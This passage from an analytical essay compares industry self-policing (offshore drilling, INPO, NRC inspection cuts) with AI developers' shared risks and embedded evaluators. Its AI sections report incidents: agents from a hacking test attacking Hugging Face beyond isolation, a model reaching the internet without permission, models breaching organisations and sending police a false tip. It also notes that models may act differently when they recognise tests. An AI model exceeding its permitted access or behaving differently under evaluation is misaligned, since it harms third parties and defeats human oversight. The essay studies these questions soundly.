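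Charlie Williams, the Center's director, replied that it had already made progress in all the areas the committee had identified. In Oil & Gas Journal's *Center's director responds to NAS report on improving offshore safety* (2016), he said, "We'd love for everybody to be a member," but pointed out that non-members could use the Center's audit documents for free. Free access helps spread good practice, but it also gives companies one less reason to join.

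### The companies outside the Center

Members accounted for about 75% of the hours worked offshore in 2022 and 78% in 2024. The Center reported the 2024 figure, and Bud's Offshore Energy, a specialist blog, confirmed it against BSEE's data. The blog's list of non-members included Cox, which had by far the most violations in 2024. Only two drilling contractors belonged, and Transocean, which operated the Deepwater Horizon, was not one of them. No company that specializes in running production platforms for others had joined.

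The blog compared the deaths in the Center's reports with the occupational deaths in BSEE's records.

| Year | Deaths in the Center's reports | Occupational deaths in BSEE's records |
|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 2 | 4 |
| 2021 | 1 | 2 |
| 2022 | 0 | 5 |
| 2023 | 0 | 0 |
| 2024 | 0 | 1 |
| Total | 3 | 12 |

If deaths had been proportional to hours worked, members would have had about nine of the 12. At least six of the deaths that the Center left out happened at facilities run by non-members, so it was not hiding its members' accidents in those cases. But the 2024 death happened during work for a member. According to the blog, the Center has strengthened companies' safety systems and spread good practice, but its data are too incomplete to measure the industry's safety.

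By these figures, non-members also seem to have been more dangerous, since they did about a fifth of the work and had at least half the deaths. This is weak evidence, because four of the 12 deaths came from one helicopter crash. If the pattern is real, some of the worst offshore companies never joined the Center, so its members cannot put pressure on them at its meetings. The early Responsible Care program had the opposite problem, because the chemical association's members included many heavy polluters.

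Small companies have a financial reason to stay out. The precaution in the earlier example saves a company $12 million because an accident would cost it $1.2 billion. A company worth $150 million cannot lose more than that, so the same precaution saves it at most $1.5 million. Federal law further weakened the incentive by capping an operator's liability for most spill damages at $75 million, although the operator still had to pay the full cleanup cost. After the blowout, Congress considered raising the cap to as much as $10 billion, but the effort stalled when members learned that small operators might not be able to afford the insurance.

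The government could have dealt with both problems by requiring companies to join before they got a lease. It had not done so by 2016, when the National Academies committee raised compulsory membership again, and the blog still called for it after the 2024 figures came out.

### Reactor start-ups and INPO

Every American utility with a nuclear plant still belongs to INPO. Newer companies are much less committed, as Camacho (2026), in *A critical moment for the nuclear safety policeman*, reported for E&E News. He contacted the nine companies in an Energy Department pilot program for advanced reactors, which aimed to have reactors sustaining a nuclear reaction by July 4, 2026. Only one of them, Natura Resources, was in INPO's program for reactor suppliers. (A month later, POWER's *State of the Nuclear Industry 2026* (2026) put the number of companies in the pilot at ten.)

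| Company | Position on INPO, April 2026 |
|---|---|
| Natura Resources | Already in the supplier program |
| Oklo | Hoped to join as early as 2026 |
| Aalo Atomics, Deep Fission, Last Energy | Might join, but made no commitment |
| Radiant Industries, Terrestrial Energy | Replied without answering the question |
| Antares Nuclear, Valar Atomics | Did not reply |

Aalo gave the fullest explanation. Its adviser Jimmy Glotfelty said that INPO's model might need adapting for smaller reactors, and that it was "too early" to commit before Aalo knew how the NRC would oversee commercial microreactors. Aalo would use INPO's best practices in the meantime. The NRC had finished a new licensing framework for all kinds of reactor in March, but its special framework for microreactors was still a proposal in May, according to POWER's *How Trump's EO 14300 Is Reshaping NRC Nuclear Licensing and Regulation*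 (2026).

Scott Morris, a former NRC official who now advises the industry, gave Camacho a less flattering explanation. He said the start-ups are trying to make money and will question anything that doesn't directly contribute to their profits. They have not seen INPO make a plant more reliable, so to them it looks like more red tape.

Jeff Place, an executive vice president at INPO, replied that INPO was doing better with newcomers than the pilot suggested. Eleven reactor vendors were in its supplier program, including established companies such as Westinghouse and GE Vernova Hitachi and the newcomers NuScale, TerraPower and X-energy. INPO had signed nondisclosure agreements with seven more companies and was in early talks with another five. Place said these were most of the front-runners among new nuclear companies, and that the few INPO had not talked to included some in the pilot.

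By his figures, INPO has reached well beyond its old members. But a nondisclosure agreement only lets two sides talk in confidence, and a company can sign one without agreeing to INPO inspections. INPO cannot evaluate and grade a plant that has not been built, so even the 11 vendors have not accepted the evaluations and grades that utilities accept.

### Why the utilities joined and some start-ups have not

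INPO's founding members had all at least begun building a plant, so each had already invested a lot of money in one. Many of the new companies still had only designs in April 2026. A fairer test is whether they join when they start building and running reactors, and some have now reached that stage. According to POWER's *A Syzygy in Nuclear Energy* (2026), reactors of five designs first sustained a nuclear reaction between June and early November.

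Utilities also get their money back from INPO membership more easily than start-ups would. Place estimated that recovering from even a simple emergency shutdown costs roughly $10 million. INPO's 2010 budget was $99 million, a little under $1 million for each of the country's 104 reactors. If membership prevents one shutdown per reactor every ten years, it roughly pays for itself, ignoring inflation. A start-up with no running reactor has no shutdowns to prevent. Once it has a small reactor running, an outage will probably cost less because the reactor produces less electricity.

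Start-ups also see the risk differently. A small reactor contains much less fuel than a large one, so its owner can reasonably argue that its worst accident would do less harm. But the public and investors may not care about the difference. American utilities' shares fell after Chernobyl, and the Fukushima accident in 2011 halted a revival of nuclear power that many had expected in the United States.

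A start-up's investors can lose only what they put in, like the owners of a small oil company. The utilities could lose far more if a start-up's accident turned the public against nuclear power, so they have a reason to pay for the start-up's inspections. For the same reason, a very large company in the earlier model gains by subsidizing a small one's precautions. INPO has made a start by inviting newcomers onto an advisory committee that helps decide what support they need. It could also offer them cheap or free membership until their reactors earn money.

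### The NRC's smaller inspection program

The NRC was cutting its inspections while INPO was trying to recruit the newcomers. Two weeks before the vote, Nilsen (2026) reported for CNN, in *Trump has undermined the agency tasked with making sure America never has another nuclear meltdown*, that the proposal would reduce yearly inspection hours by about 40% overall, with cuts of 56% for emergency preparedness and 30% for reactor safety. The NRC would keep the two inspectors it typically bases at each plant.

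The commissioners had already approved this change when E&E News called it a plan in April. Herrera (2026), the NRC's acting secretary, recorded their approval in *Staff Requirements*, a memo dated March 25. In *Backgrounder on Realizing Efficiencies in the Reactor Oversight Process*, the NRC puts the reduction in routine inspection hours at 38%, counting changes it made in 2025 and others it had proposed for security. The law firm Morgan Lewis instead gives 38% for safety inspections and 50% for security in *Continuing Its Reform Push, NRC Approves Significant Revisions to Reactor Oversight Process* (2026). The NRC also retired eight security inspection procedures, including those on access control and workers' fitness for duty, according to Nuclear News' *NRC approves overhaul of FOF inspections, baseline security programs* (2026).

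NRC officials justified the cuts by pointing to the industry's record. Jeremy Groom, who was in charge of reactor regulation, told staff that inspections of security, radiation protection and emergency preparedness found little because plant owners had good practices. The NRC's chairman, Ho Nieh, gave INPO much of the credit for the industry's safety and told Camacho that INPO's process was "way more intrusive than anything the NRC does".

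It makes sense to spend fewer hours on inspections that rarely find anything, but few findings can also mean that inspectors are missing something, as they did at Davis-Besse. An NRC employee told Nilsen that inspectors had "found stuff the plants did not find", some of it significant. The same employee did not expect the cuts to lead to another major accident.

Nieh's reliance on INPO is harder to defend, because utilities listen to INPO partly out of fear of the NRC. The NRC can still close a plant, but with fewer inspections it is less likely to learn that it should. In the earlier example, a $20 million fine is enough when inspectors catch nine offenders in ten. If they catch only six in ten, the fine must rise to $30 million. A 38% cut in inspection hours should reduce detection by much less than 38% if the NRC has dropped the least useful inspections.

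The commissioners kept the inspection that matters most for self-regulation, which checks whether a plant finds and fixes its own problems. According to *Problem Identification and Resolution (PI&R) and Engineering Inspection Procedure Changes*, by NRC engineers Obadina and Siwy, it will take place every three years, whether or not something has gone wrong. But the team will have two members instead of four and will cover one area instead of four. The inspection will average 35 hours a year.

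Patty Murray and Marcy Kaptur, the senior Democrats on the congressional committees that fund the NRC, wrote to Nieh on September 18 (Senate Appropriations Committee, 2026). They questioned whether the NRC had adequately evaluated the combined effect of its many changes, and asked what would make it restore a requirement it had removed.

### Whether insurers or the NRC could bring the start-ups in

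According to Camacho, insurers already use INPO's practices as a key reference when they decide whether to cover a reactor and at what price. They may rely on INPO's opinion even more for a new design, because it has no accident record. NEIL also requires its customers to belong to INPO or show equivalent oversight.

A start-up might struggle to join NEIL, because it probably lacks the credit rating NEIL wants and would have to put up collateral instead. A company with a small, cheap reactor might prefer to buy as little property insurance as it can. The insurers' influence will therefore depend partly on how much cover the NRC requires owners of small reactors to buy.

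The NRC has a more direct way to bring start-ups into INPO. Utilities already satisfy the NRC's training rules by getting INPO's accreditation. Many start-ups want to run their own plants, so they will need trained operators, and Camacho reports that they are looking to INPO for help. If the NRC kept strict training rules for small reactors and accepted INPO's accreditation as one way to meet them, joining would save a start-up work. The NRC could also reserve lighter inspections for owners that INPO evaluates, which would make membership valuable even to a company that doubts INPO's advice.

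Companies in the Energy Department's pilot will reach this point soon if they want to sell electricity commercially. In October 2026 the NRC finished a rule that lets them reuse test data from the department's program in commercial license applications, according to FedScoop's *NRC finalizes rule allowing commercial reactor license applicants to reuse DOE, DOD data*. Valar Atomics and Deep Fission supported the rule. The NRC says it will still review each application independently, and it could then ask how the company plans to learn from other operators' mistakes.

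The NRC may not want to add conditions, though. President Donald Trump has ordered it to decide applications for new reactors within 18 months and wants to quadruple the country's nuclear capacity by 2050. Commissioner Bradley Crowell also told Congress in May that the agency had lost many of its most experienced staff, and the White House has proposed cutting nearly 200 more jobs.

The inspection cuts approved in March apply to the large reactors that utilities already run, all of which INPO evaluates. If the NRC gives start-ups similar cuts without requiring them to join INPO, it will be relying on a safety record that other companies built under closer inspection.

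## Whether AI developers share one another's risks

In October 2026 Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude AI models, applied to sell its shares to the public. Its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) describes a risk that William Lee would have recognized. Even if Anthropic's own models did no harm, a serious incident involving any frontier AI "could trigger broad reputational damage to the AI industry", according to Boston 25 News' *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback from runaway AI*, and could lead to public backlash and sweeping regulation.

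The law requires companies to disclose such risks. Jay Ritter, who studies share offerings at the University of Florida, points out in CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks* that most companies list many. So the warning does not show how likely or costly Anthropic's executives think such an incident would be. The utilities went further and paid for inspectors to visit one another's plants.

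### Few developers and one public image

Trout argued in 2025 that an "AI Three Mile Island", a rare and heavily publicized disaster at one company, would hurt every developer. His argument depends on what customers can see. Everyday faults are fairly visible, since anyone can look up how often a chatbot invents facts, and a developer that fixes them wins customers. Rare, severe failures are much harder to foresee, even for a business that has built an AI system into its operations, so after a disaster at one developer, customers would have little basis for trusting the others. In the worst case, Trout expects an "AI winter" in which the industry shrinks and the public loses the benefits of AI for a generation.

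He also describes a danger philosophers call the unilateralist's curse, which would exist even if no company were selfish. Suppose each of five developers wants to avoid harm but has a 5% chance of wrongly judging a dangerous model to be safe. If their mistakes are independent, the chance that at least one of them releases such a model is about 23%. With 20 developers it is about 64%. Well-meaning companies therefore have reason to check one another's judgment as well as honesty.

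Only a handful of companies make the most capable AI systems, which should reduce free-riding. In the earlier model, a company in a group of five bears enough of the shared loss to buy the precaution without any penalty. But many more companies could damage the industry's reputation. The research institute Epoch AI estimates that open models, which anyone can download, trail the best closed ones by only about four months, according to Yeni Şafak's *Anthropic IPO faces commoditization risks*. Some of the strongest open models come from Chinese companies such as Moonshot. An agreement among the American leaders would leave these companies out, much as the Center for Offshore Safety leaves out many drilling companies.

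Shared risk can also give companies a reason to hide problems. After the Three Mile Island accident, the plant's owner sued its reactor manufacturer, and evidence of failings on both sides began to come out. The case then settled abruptly. Trout, relying on a 1983 opinion article in *The Washington Post*, writes that other nuclear owners had pressed for the settlement to avoid more bad publicity. If so, they may have kept useful safety information from the public.

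### What the incidents of 2026 cost other developers

When Trout wrote, the AI industry had not had a major accident. In July 2026 OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, disclosed that its models had attacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. The attack came out of a test of the models' hacking skills. METR, a research group that tests AI systems, investigated and reported in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration...* (August 2026) that about 700 of some 1,200 agents, which are AI systems that carry out tasks with little supervision, had taken part in the attack. OpenAI had meant to keep the agents isolated from one another.

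In September OpenAI disclosed that its models had also interacted with government websites, including those of the Securities and Exchange Commission and the Census Bureau. The company said the models had read only public information (Keith, 2026, *FTC Opens Probe of AI Giants Anthropic, OpenAI Over Consumer Risks*).

Outsiders had good reason to suspect the whole industry, because more than one company had safety or security problems. Anthropic said in July 2026 that its models had breached three organizations during badly configured tests, according to Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests*. Anthropic's models later tried to get into government sites, and one sent the Philadelphia police a false tip about a homicide, according to Engadget's *FTC subpoenas OpenAI and Anthropic following safety failures*. Meta delayed its Muse model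 over safety and security concerns.

The clearest consequence for companies that were not involved is an investigation by the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the federal consumer protection agency. In September the FTC confirmed that it was investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other AI companies (CBS News, *FTC investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other companies over potential AI risks*). It is looking into unfair or deceptive practices and possible harm to consumers, and its investigations can end in civil penalties (The Pulse of NH, *FTC opens probe into safety of AI, including Anthropic and OpenAI*, 2026).

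So far, legal trouble has fallen mainly on the companies that had the incidents. The FTC sent its first subpoenas to OpenAI and Anthropic, though Engadget reports that demands to other AI companies are to follow. Eight state attorneys general sued OpenAI alone. The attack on Hugging Face probably did not start the FTC's inquiry, since Axios reported in *FTC probes OpenAI, Anthropic over AI safety* (September 2026) that it began before OpenAI disclosed the attack. But the incidents may have made the inquiry more serious, since the FTC later demanded documents about them.

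After Three Mile Island, the NRC delayed certifying new plants whose owners had done nothing wrong. No American regulator licenses AI models that way, and in November 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, was still asking Congress to let a regulator block dangerous releases. An incident at one AI developer therefore cannot yet delay another's product the way the accident delayed other companies' plants.

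It is harder to find evidence that a rival's accident reduced a developer's revenue. Anthropic's sales grew by 45% in the third quarter of 2026, when the Hugging Face attack happened, after growing by 145% in the second. The blogger thezvi, in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, attributes much of the slowdown to Anthropic's own models, some of which users disliked, and writes that Anthropic struggled relative to OpenAI. If customers had been punishing the company responsible for the attack, Anthropic should have gained on it. However, Anthropic had incidents of its own, so it was not a pure bystander.

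Investors' trust is just as hard to judge. Anthropic's estimated value fell from $2 trillion in mid-August to about $1.5 trillion by late October, but Yeni Şafak links the fall to slowing growth and cheaper competitors. On November 19 the company still completed the largest share offering in history, raising $81.3 billion, according to UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026).

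Researchers could now measure S better by applying the method they used on utilities after Three Mile Island, because Anthropic's shares trade every day and nearly all its revenue comes from AI. If those shares fall sharply after another developer's next serious incident, the drop will provide the first good estimate of S for this industry.

Some developers also depend on one another through contracts. Anthropic has agreed to spend up to $120.5 billion on computing from SpaceXAI, Elon Musk's AI company, by 2029, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing warns of catastrophic AI risks to humanity*. Google competes with Anthropic but also owns shares in it, supplies it and resells its models. If an accident shut Anthropic down, these companies would lose a large customer. They therefore have a reason to want Anthropic to be safe, but an equally strong reason to want it to keep growing,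 because a cautious Anthropic would need fewer chips. Utilities did not have this interest in one another's growth.

### What a developer gains by skipping a precaution

A utility in 1980 could not take customers from another utility whose reactor was out of service. AI developers sell to many of the same customers, who can switch to a better or cheaper model. In the latest quarter before Anthropic filed, models less than six months old brought in more than 80% of its revenue. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google have each led the market, but none for long. Prices are also falling. OpenAI cut its prices fivefold in July, and Anthropic cut the price of its Opus models by 20% in September.

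Anthropic has also committed at least $417 billion since late 2025 to renting chips and servers, nearly 13 years of revenue at its early 2026 pace. It owes this money even if sales fall, which makes a delay more expensive. According to Yeni Şafak, Anthropic told investors that its safety measures might make its models improve more slowly than those of less cautious rivals. It also warned that the rest of the industry might not adopt similar measures, according to NDTV Profit's *Anthropic S-1 Confronts Doomsday*.

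Anthropic had pledged to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. In February 2026 it dropped the pledge and said it would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor (Semafor, *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*, February 2026). Anthropic was founded largely to reduce the dangers of AI, and a company less worried about them would have had even less reason to keep such a promise.

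The earlier model can include this pressure. Let g be the profit a company gains by skipping the precaution, because its product reaches customers sooner. The company now buys the precaution only if

p(L + S) ≥ c + g

The precaution still costs $30 million and is still worth $12 million to the company. If g is $100 million, another invented figure, the expected penalty needed to make the company comply rises from $18 million to $118 million. If inspectors catch nine offenders in ten, the fine must be about $131 million instead of $20 million.

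Having few companies no longer solves the problem either. The table again divides a $10 billion loss of reputation among companies of equal size.

| Number of companies | Own gain from the precaution | Expected penalty needed without g | Expected penalty needed when g is $100 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | $12 million | $18 million | $118 million |
| 20 | $15 million | $15 million | $115 million |
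| 10 | $20 million | $10 million | $110 million |
| 5 | $30 million | none | $100 million |

A group of five companies would buy the precaution without a penalty only if each expected an accident to cost it $12 billion in reputational damage, six times the figure in the table.

The $100 million comes mostly from rivals' customers, so the industry does not gain it. If all 50 companies bought the precaution, each would still be $80 million better off than if none did. The companies therefore have the same reason to want a common rule as they would without competition, but each is much more tempted to break it.

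Real developers have far more at stake than the companies in the example. Bowen, Castanias and Daley estimate that the average utility lost 4% of its value after Three Mile Island. The same loss for a company worth $1.5 trillion would be $60 billion, so lowering the chance of such an accident by one percentage point would be worth $600 million to Anthropic. That $600 million equals only about three days of Anthropic's third-quarter sales. A precaution that delayed a model enough to cut one quarter's sales by 4% would cost more. This rough calculation leaves out the lawsuits and lost customers that would follow an accident at Anthropic itself. It also treats all lost sales as lost profit, which overstates the cost of the delay, but perhaps not by much, since the payments for chips are fixed.

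Trout expects competition to lead developers to spend heavily on preventing frequent errors that annoy customers, because a more reliable product sells better. Skipping those precautions loses sales, so g is negative for them. He thinks developers neglect rare catastrophes, since preventing something that customers have never seen wins few sales. As evidence he cites reports of companies rushing tests for dangerous capabilities. He also cites a survey in which 70% of machine learning experts wanted safety research to have higher priority, though that shows what researchers want, not what companies spend.

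Trout adds that a start-up that falls behind may lose its investors and have to close or sell itself, so its managers fear a slow year more than an unlikely disaster. This point is weaker for Anthropic now than when he made it, because the company has about $131 billion on hand. But more money does not correct the other problem he suspects, which is that the company willing to build the most powerful systems fastest is often the one that most underestimates the danger.

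### The calls to slow down

On September 12, 2026, Amodei published an essay calling on the industry to pace the development of advanced AI. According to Berkowitz (2026), in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*, the four biggest AI developers had endorsed a slower pace within nine hours. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, wrote that he agreed, and Musk also voiced support. Companies that rarely agree were publicly describing a common problem, much as the utilities had in 1979.

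Within a year of Three Mile Island, the utilities had a budget, a staff and dues from most eligible companies. Turning the AI developers' agreement into action looked harder (ABC News, *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety*, 2026), and not every developer wanted to. Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, implied that an industry-wide slowdown was unnecessary and pointed to Meta's own decision to delay Muse (ETV Bharat, *Zuckerberg Says Meta Delayed Muse AI Launch Over Safety Concerns*, September 2026). He had a reasonable point that a company can delay a risky product without an agreement, but in the model it does so only when its own expected loss is larger than its gain from going ahead, and most of the loss may fall on others.

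Anthropic said in its October filing that it would let outside evaluators work inside the company whatever its rivals did. By thezvi's reading, it would slow down only together with the rest of the industry, and expected to lose to its rivals if it failed to use AI to improve AI. On November 30 it announced that it would delay the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks, to improve security and the model's alignment with human values. Amodei stressed that no incident had caused the delay, and acknowledged that smaller research projects would continue and make up for some of the lost time. OpenAI had already paused training and evaluating most of its capable models in September, after a model got onto the internet without permission, and it said the pause had hurt its competitive position (Business Standard's *Is AI development outpacing human control?*).

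These decisions count against the simplest version of the model, in which no company gives up g voluntarily. A short delay may cost less than the companies claim, or their leaders may care about more than profit. Anthropic's shares rose 16% on the day it announced its delay, but a broker also recommended them and they joined a major index that day, so the rise does not show that investors welcomed the delay.

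Both companies still wanted rules that would bind their rivals. Amodei said only a law could ensure that everyone complied. OpenAI asked for common standards so that careful companies would not lose to faster ones. This resembles Gunningham's assurance problem, in which a company will do its share if it is sure the others are doing theirs. But if g is large, some companies that say they would cooperate on these terms would still gain by breaking the agreement once the others had slowed down.

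An agreement would also be legally risky, because competitors who agree to slow down may look like a cartel. OpenAI has asked members of Congress whether a joint slowdown would be legal, according to the longer Chinese version of the same article, UA.News' *六周的暂停期与“上限”限制*. It also reports Semafor editor Reed Albergotti's argument that a slowdown would help the companies financially, because each stronger model costs far more to develop. If he is right, the companies would want a joint slowdown even if they expected no accidents, so their support for one is weaker evidence that they feel hostage to one another. Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chip maker Nvidia, opposed a slowdown, but Nvidia sells fewer chips if developers train fewer models.

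### Governments that want to win

After Three Mile Island, no foreign utility was ready to take over the customers of an American plant that closed, but American AI developers compete with Chinese ones. Yeni Şafak reports that Moonshot sells one of its models at half the price of Anthropic's Opus 5.5. A government that fears falling behind in AI has less reason to punish its own companies.

Hatz (2025), in *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, reviewed 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear technology, including nuclear weapons. Most scholars she covers prefer to call the competition as a whole a technology race rather than an arms race, because AI has many uses besides weapons. In one model she describes, by Stafford and colleagues (2022), closely matched competitors are particularly dangerous, and investing in safety can increase the total risk if it encourages companies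 to deploy immature systems sooner. A safety program could therefore increase risk if developers treated its approval as permission to go faster.

President Donald Trump was skeptical of calls to slow down and in September called warnings about AI a "HOAX". On September 29 he hosted technology leaders who signed voluntary commitments that he described as "morally" binding. The FTC confirmed its inquiry into AI labs the next day (Ruberry, 2026, *US watchdog to investigate AI labs for potential consumer harms*). So the federal government was investigating the industry while encouraging it to regulate itself. FTC Chairman Andrew Ferguson also sits on the White House's AI task force, which Engadget describes as more concerned with American leadership than with regulation.

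Trout adds that if the government comes to regard the developers as essential, it might rescue them after a disaster with emergency help or favorable contracts, as governments have rescued banks. A company that expects a rescue has less to lose from an accident. Trout notes that a rescue and a harsh crackdown are partly alternatives, so the more likely a rescue is, the less developers need to fear one another's mistakes.

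### Harms that would not damage the industry's reputation

Developers could fully protect their shared reputation and still leave some of the most feared harms in place. Chakravorti (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI's risks to investors*, complains that the company wrote little about the risks to everyone else, and wants developers to publish a second prospectus for the public. The complaint also applies to the free-rider model, because S measures what companies lose when people think worse of them, which excludes harm that people don't blame on them.

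AI can cause harm even when it works as its buyer intended. Anthropic's filing mentions authoritarian rulers who might use AI against their own citizens, and economic disruption greater than earlier technologies caused. Developers could inspect one another as thoroughly as INPO inspects reactors and still find no defect in a surveillance system that a government uses against its citizens.

Other harms could be so large that fear for their reputation would give developers far too little reason to prevent them, however well they policed one another. Microsoft co-founder Bill Gates said in September that AI could drive events that kill a billion people. He gave this as an opinion and did not estimate how likely it was. If it happened and the company responsible lost its entire value of $1.5 trillion, it would lose only $1,500 for each death. Even if the whole industry collapsed, the companies'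 losses would be tiny compared with the harm.

A shared reputation also draws developers' attention to the problems outsiders can see. Newspapers report an attack on Hugging Face. Anthropic warned investors of a less visible danger, that models which help build their successors could pass on flaws "difficult to detect or remediate". A developer worried about bad publicity would probably work on stopping break-ins first. Nuclear power had a similar problem at Davis-Besse, where the owner's visible performance was good for years while acid ate through the reactor's lid.

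## Inspection, sanctions and insurance for AI developers

When INPO criticized a plant, the owner had reason to listen because the inspectors had been inside, other chief executives would see the grade, the insurer would read the report, and the NRC could close the reactor. By the end of November 2026, a few frontier AI developers had begun to let inspectors in, but nobody graded the developers, they had no insurer like NEIL, and only governments could stop them.

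### The Frontier Model Forum and the White House accord

In July 2023, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the Frontier Model Forum, a safety association for companies that build the most capable models. Amazon and Meta joined in 2024. In March 2025 the members agreed to tell one another about weaknesses in their models, attempts to attack or misuse them, and dangerous new capabilities. A member that finds a way to get a chatbot to help design a pathogen can warn the others, much as utilities warn one another about faulty equipment.

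Unlike INPO, the Forum does not inspect its members, so a developer can ignore a warning. Expulsion would be a weak threat because no regulator or insurer requires membership, and an expelled company would lose only some early warnings and a little prestige.

The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which the leaders of six companies signed on September 29, 2026, includes more of what INPO does. The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026) quotes its four "layers of controls and audits". Each company promises to monitor its models for dangerous abilities and unauthorized hacking, have an internal team check that the monitoring works, bring in an independent outside auditor or evaluator, and have a committee of independent directors receive all the reports.

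The directors' committee is a good idea, judging by Peach Bottom, where INPO's early warnings went to the executives it was criticizing. But under the accord each company's results go only to its own board, whereas INPO shows every chief executive the others' grades. The accord also does not create a common auditor or a single testing method, as Business Standard's *US AI accord* points out. The signatories agreed only to meet regularly and work out standards.

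The accord is voluntary. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) summed up its terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." Amodei welcomed it but argued in November that the public is at risk if even one company abandons its voluntary commitments, according to InfoCom's *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026).

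Microsoft's chief executive and Amazon's founder attended the White House meeting but did not sign the accord, according to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord*. The table compares the accord with the Forum's 2025 membership.

| Companies | In the Frontier Model Forum | Signed the accord |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI | Yes | Yes |
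| Amazon, Microsoft | Yes | No |
| Nvidia, SpaceXAI (also called xAI) | No | Yes |
| Chinese developers such as Moonshot and DeepSeek | No | No |

### Evaluators inside Anthropic and OpenAI

An embedded evaluator is an outside safety assessor with continuing access inside a developer. On September 12, Amodei committed Anthropic to having embedded evaluators, and Altman promised the same for OpenAI. These evaluators would be more like the General Electric engineers who worked shifts at Peach Bottom than an INPO team that visits for two weeks.

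Anthropic named the consulting company Accenture as its first evaluator on September 18. Each company expects to invest at least $1 billion in this kind of work over five years, according to Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026). But the two companies already ran a joint business group, and a group of evaluators argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the developers they assess (Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*). Anthropic seems to accept the principle. Its *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) lists independence among the things an evaluator needs and says evaluators should not own shares in the company they assess.

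The next dispute was over publication. Amodei had said evaluators should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control". But Reuters' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews* quoted unnamed people as saying that, as late as October 5, both Anthropic and OpenAI were seeking strict control over what evaluators could publish. Anthropic replied that this did not describe all its discussions, and OpenAI said it wanted only to redact confidential information.

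Ten days later Anthropic announced much better terms for METR, the nonprofit that had investigated the Hugging Face attack. OpenAI followed on November 16 with agreements with METR and three other research groups, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. The table compares METR's terms at Anthropic, as NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push* reports them, with Apollo's at OpenAI.

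| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo Research at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Team | Six people | Six people for four months |
| Access | About the same internal systems as Anthropic's own risk assessors | Selected models, training data and records of flagged behavior |
| Off limits | Customer data, legally privileged information, the design of the model | Anything OpenAI withholds for technical, security or intellectual property reasons |
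| Publication | Anthropic cannot veto findings; it can require narrow redactions, which METR can challenge in public | Public reports, in which Apollo can explain the limits on its work |

These reviews take a lot of staff time. The three researchers who investigated the Hugging Face attack spent six days on site, or 18 working days in total. An INPO team of 15 to 20 people spends two weeks at a plant, or 150 to 200 working days. Apollo's six people would spend about 500 working days at OpenAI if they worked there full time.

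Apollo's access to OpenAI's staff is much more limited. If an employee OpenAI has not pre-approved contacts Apollo's team, the team must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, also complained to NPR that none of the four groups can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages, according to HeadTopics' *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). OpenAI replied that no standards for embedded evaluation exist yet, that assessors can ask to talk to other employees, and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time.

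Staff may also be nervous about talking. OpenAI fired three employees in October, saying they had mishandled sensitive company information. Two of them believed they were fired for how they had communicated with outside evaluators, and one said his former colleagues were now afraid to speak (CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026)). OpenAI disputed his account. Even if OpenAI is right, employees who are unsure what the rules allow will probably say less.

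Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026) credits OpenAI with voluntarily choosing credible groups, but says the program falls short of Altman's pledge. OpenAI presented the program as supporting its commitments under the accord, which requires only an independent auditor or evaluator. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) objects that OpenAI set different terms for each group and often approves the individual team members. OpenAI acknowledged that METR's assessment would be narrower than what METR had proposed in October.

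A developer that chooses its evaluators can also drop them, and may be paying them. Anthropic, for example, pays Accenture directly. Utilities also pay for INPO's inspectors, but through dues that every member owes, and no utility can pick a more lenient team. The Frontier Model Forum could do the same by collecting dues and assigning evaluators, but its members would have to let it make that choice.

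### Why a model is harder to inspect than a reactor

INPO's inspectors know what a well-run reactor looks like, but nobody has a comparable measure of a safe AI model. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies how people might lose control of AI, says it is very difficult to ensure that test results reveal much beyond the specific settings of the test (NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026)). In the same report, the Stanford researcher Anka Reuel says evaluations become less accurate as systems become more complex. When evaluators test a group of agents working together instead of one model, many more things can affect the result.

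A model may also behave differently when it recognizes a test. At Peach Bottom, an operator warned the operator relieving him that INPO was watching. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) reports that Apollo's earlier research with OpenAI found that a model's awareness of evaluation and oversight affects its behavior. An inspector can deal with a wary operator by staying for months, but a model could learn during training to recognize tests. Apollo therefore plans to examine what a model's training rewards and how the model behaves when OpenAI's staff use it, as well as its test results.

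The records are also enormous. The Hugging Face investigators had so much material that they delegated a large part of the analysis to AI agents, though they considered the agents' judgment far worse than a human researcher's.

Models also change much faster than reactors. Inspections every two years, like INPO's, would miss several generations of models. It makes more sense to inspect how a company trains, tests and monitors its models, because those practices probably last longer than any one model.

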